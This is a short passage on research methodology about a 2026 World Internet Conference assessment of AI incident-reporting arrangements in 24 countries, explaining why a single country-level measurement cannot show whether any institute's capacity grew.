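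A larger sample would help only if it were measured at least twice. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries in 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. It assessed countries rather than institutes, and only once, so it can't show whether any institute's capacity grew. The organisers plan to repeat the assessment annually, and if they keep the same indicators, the next edition could at least show which countries had changed.
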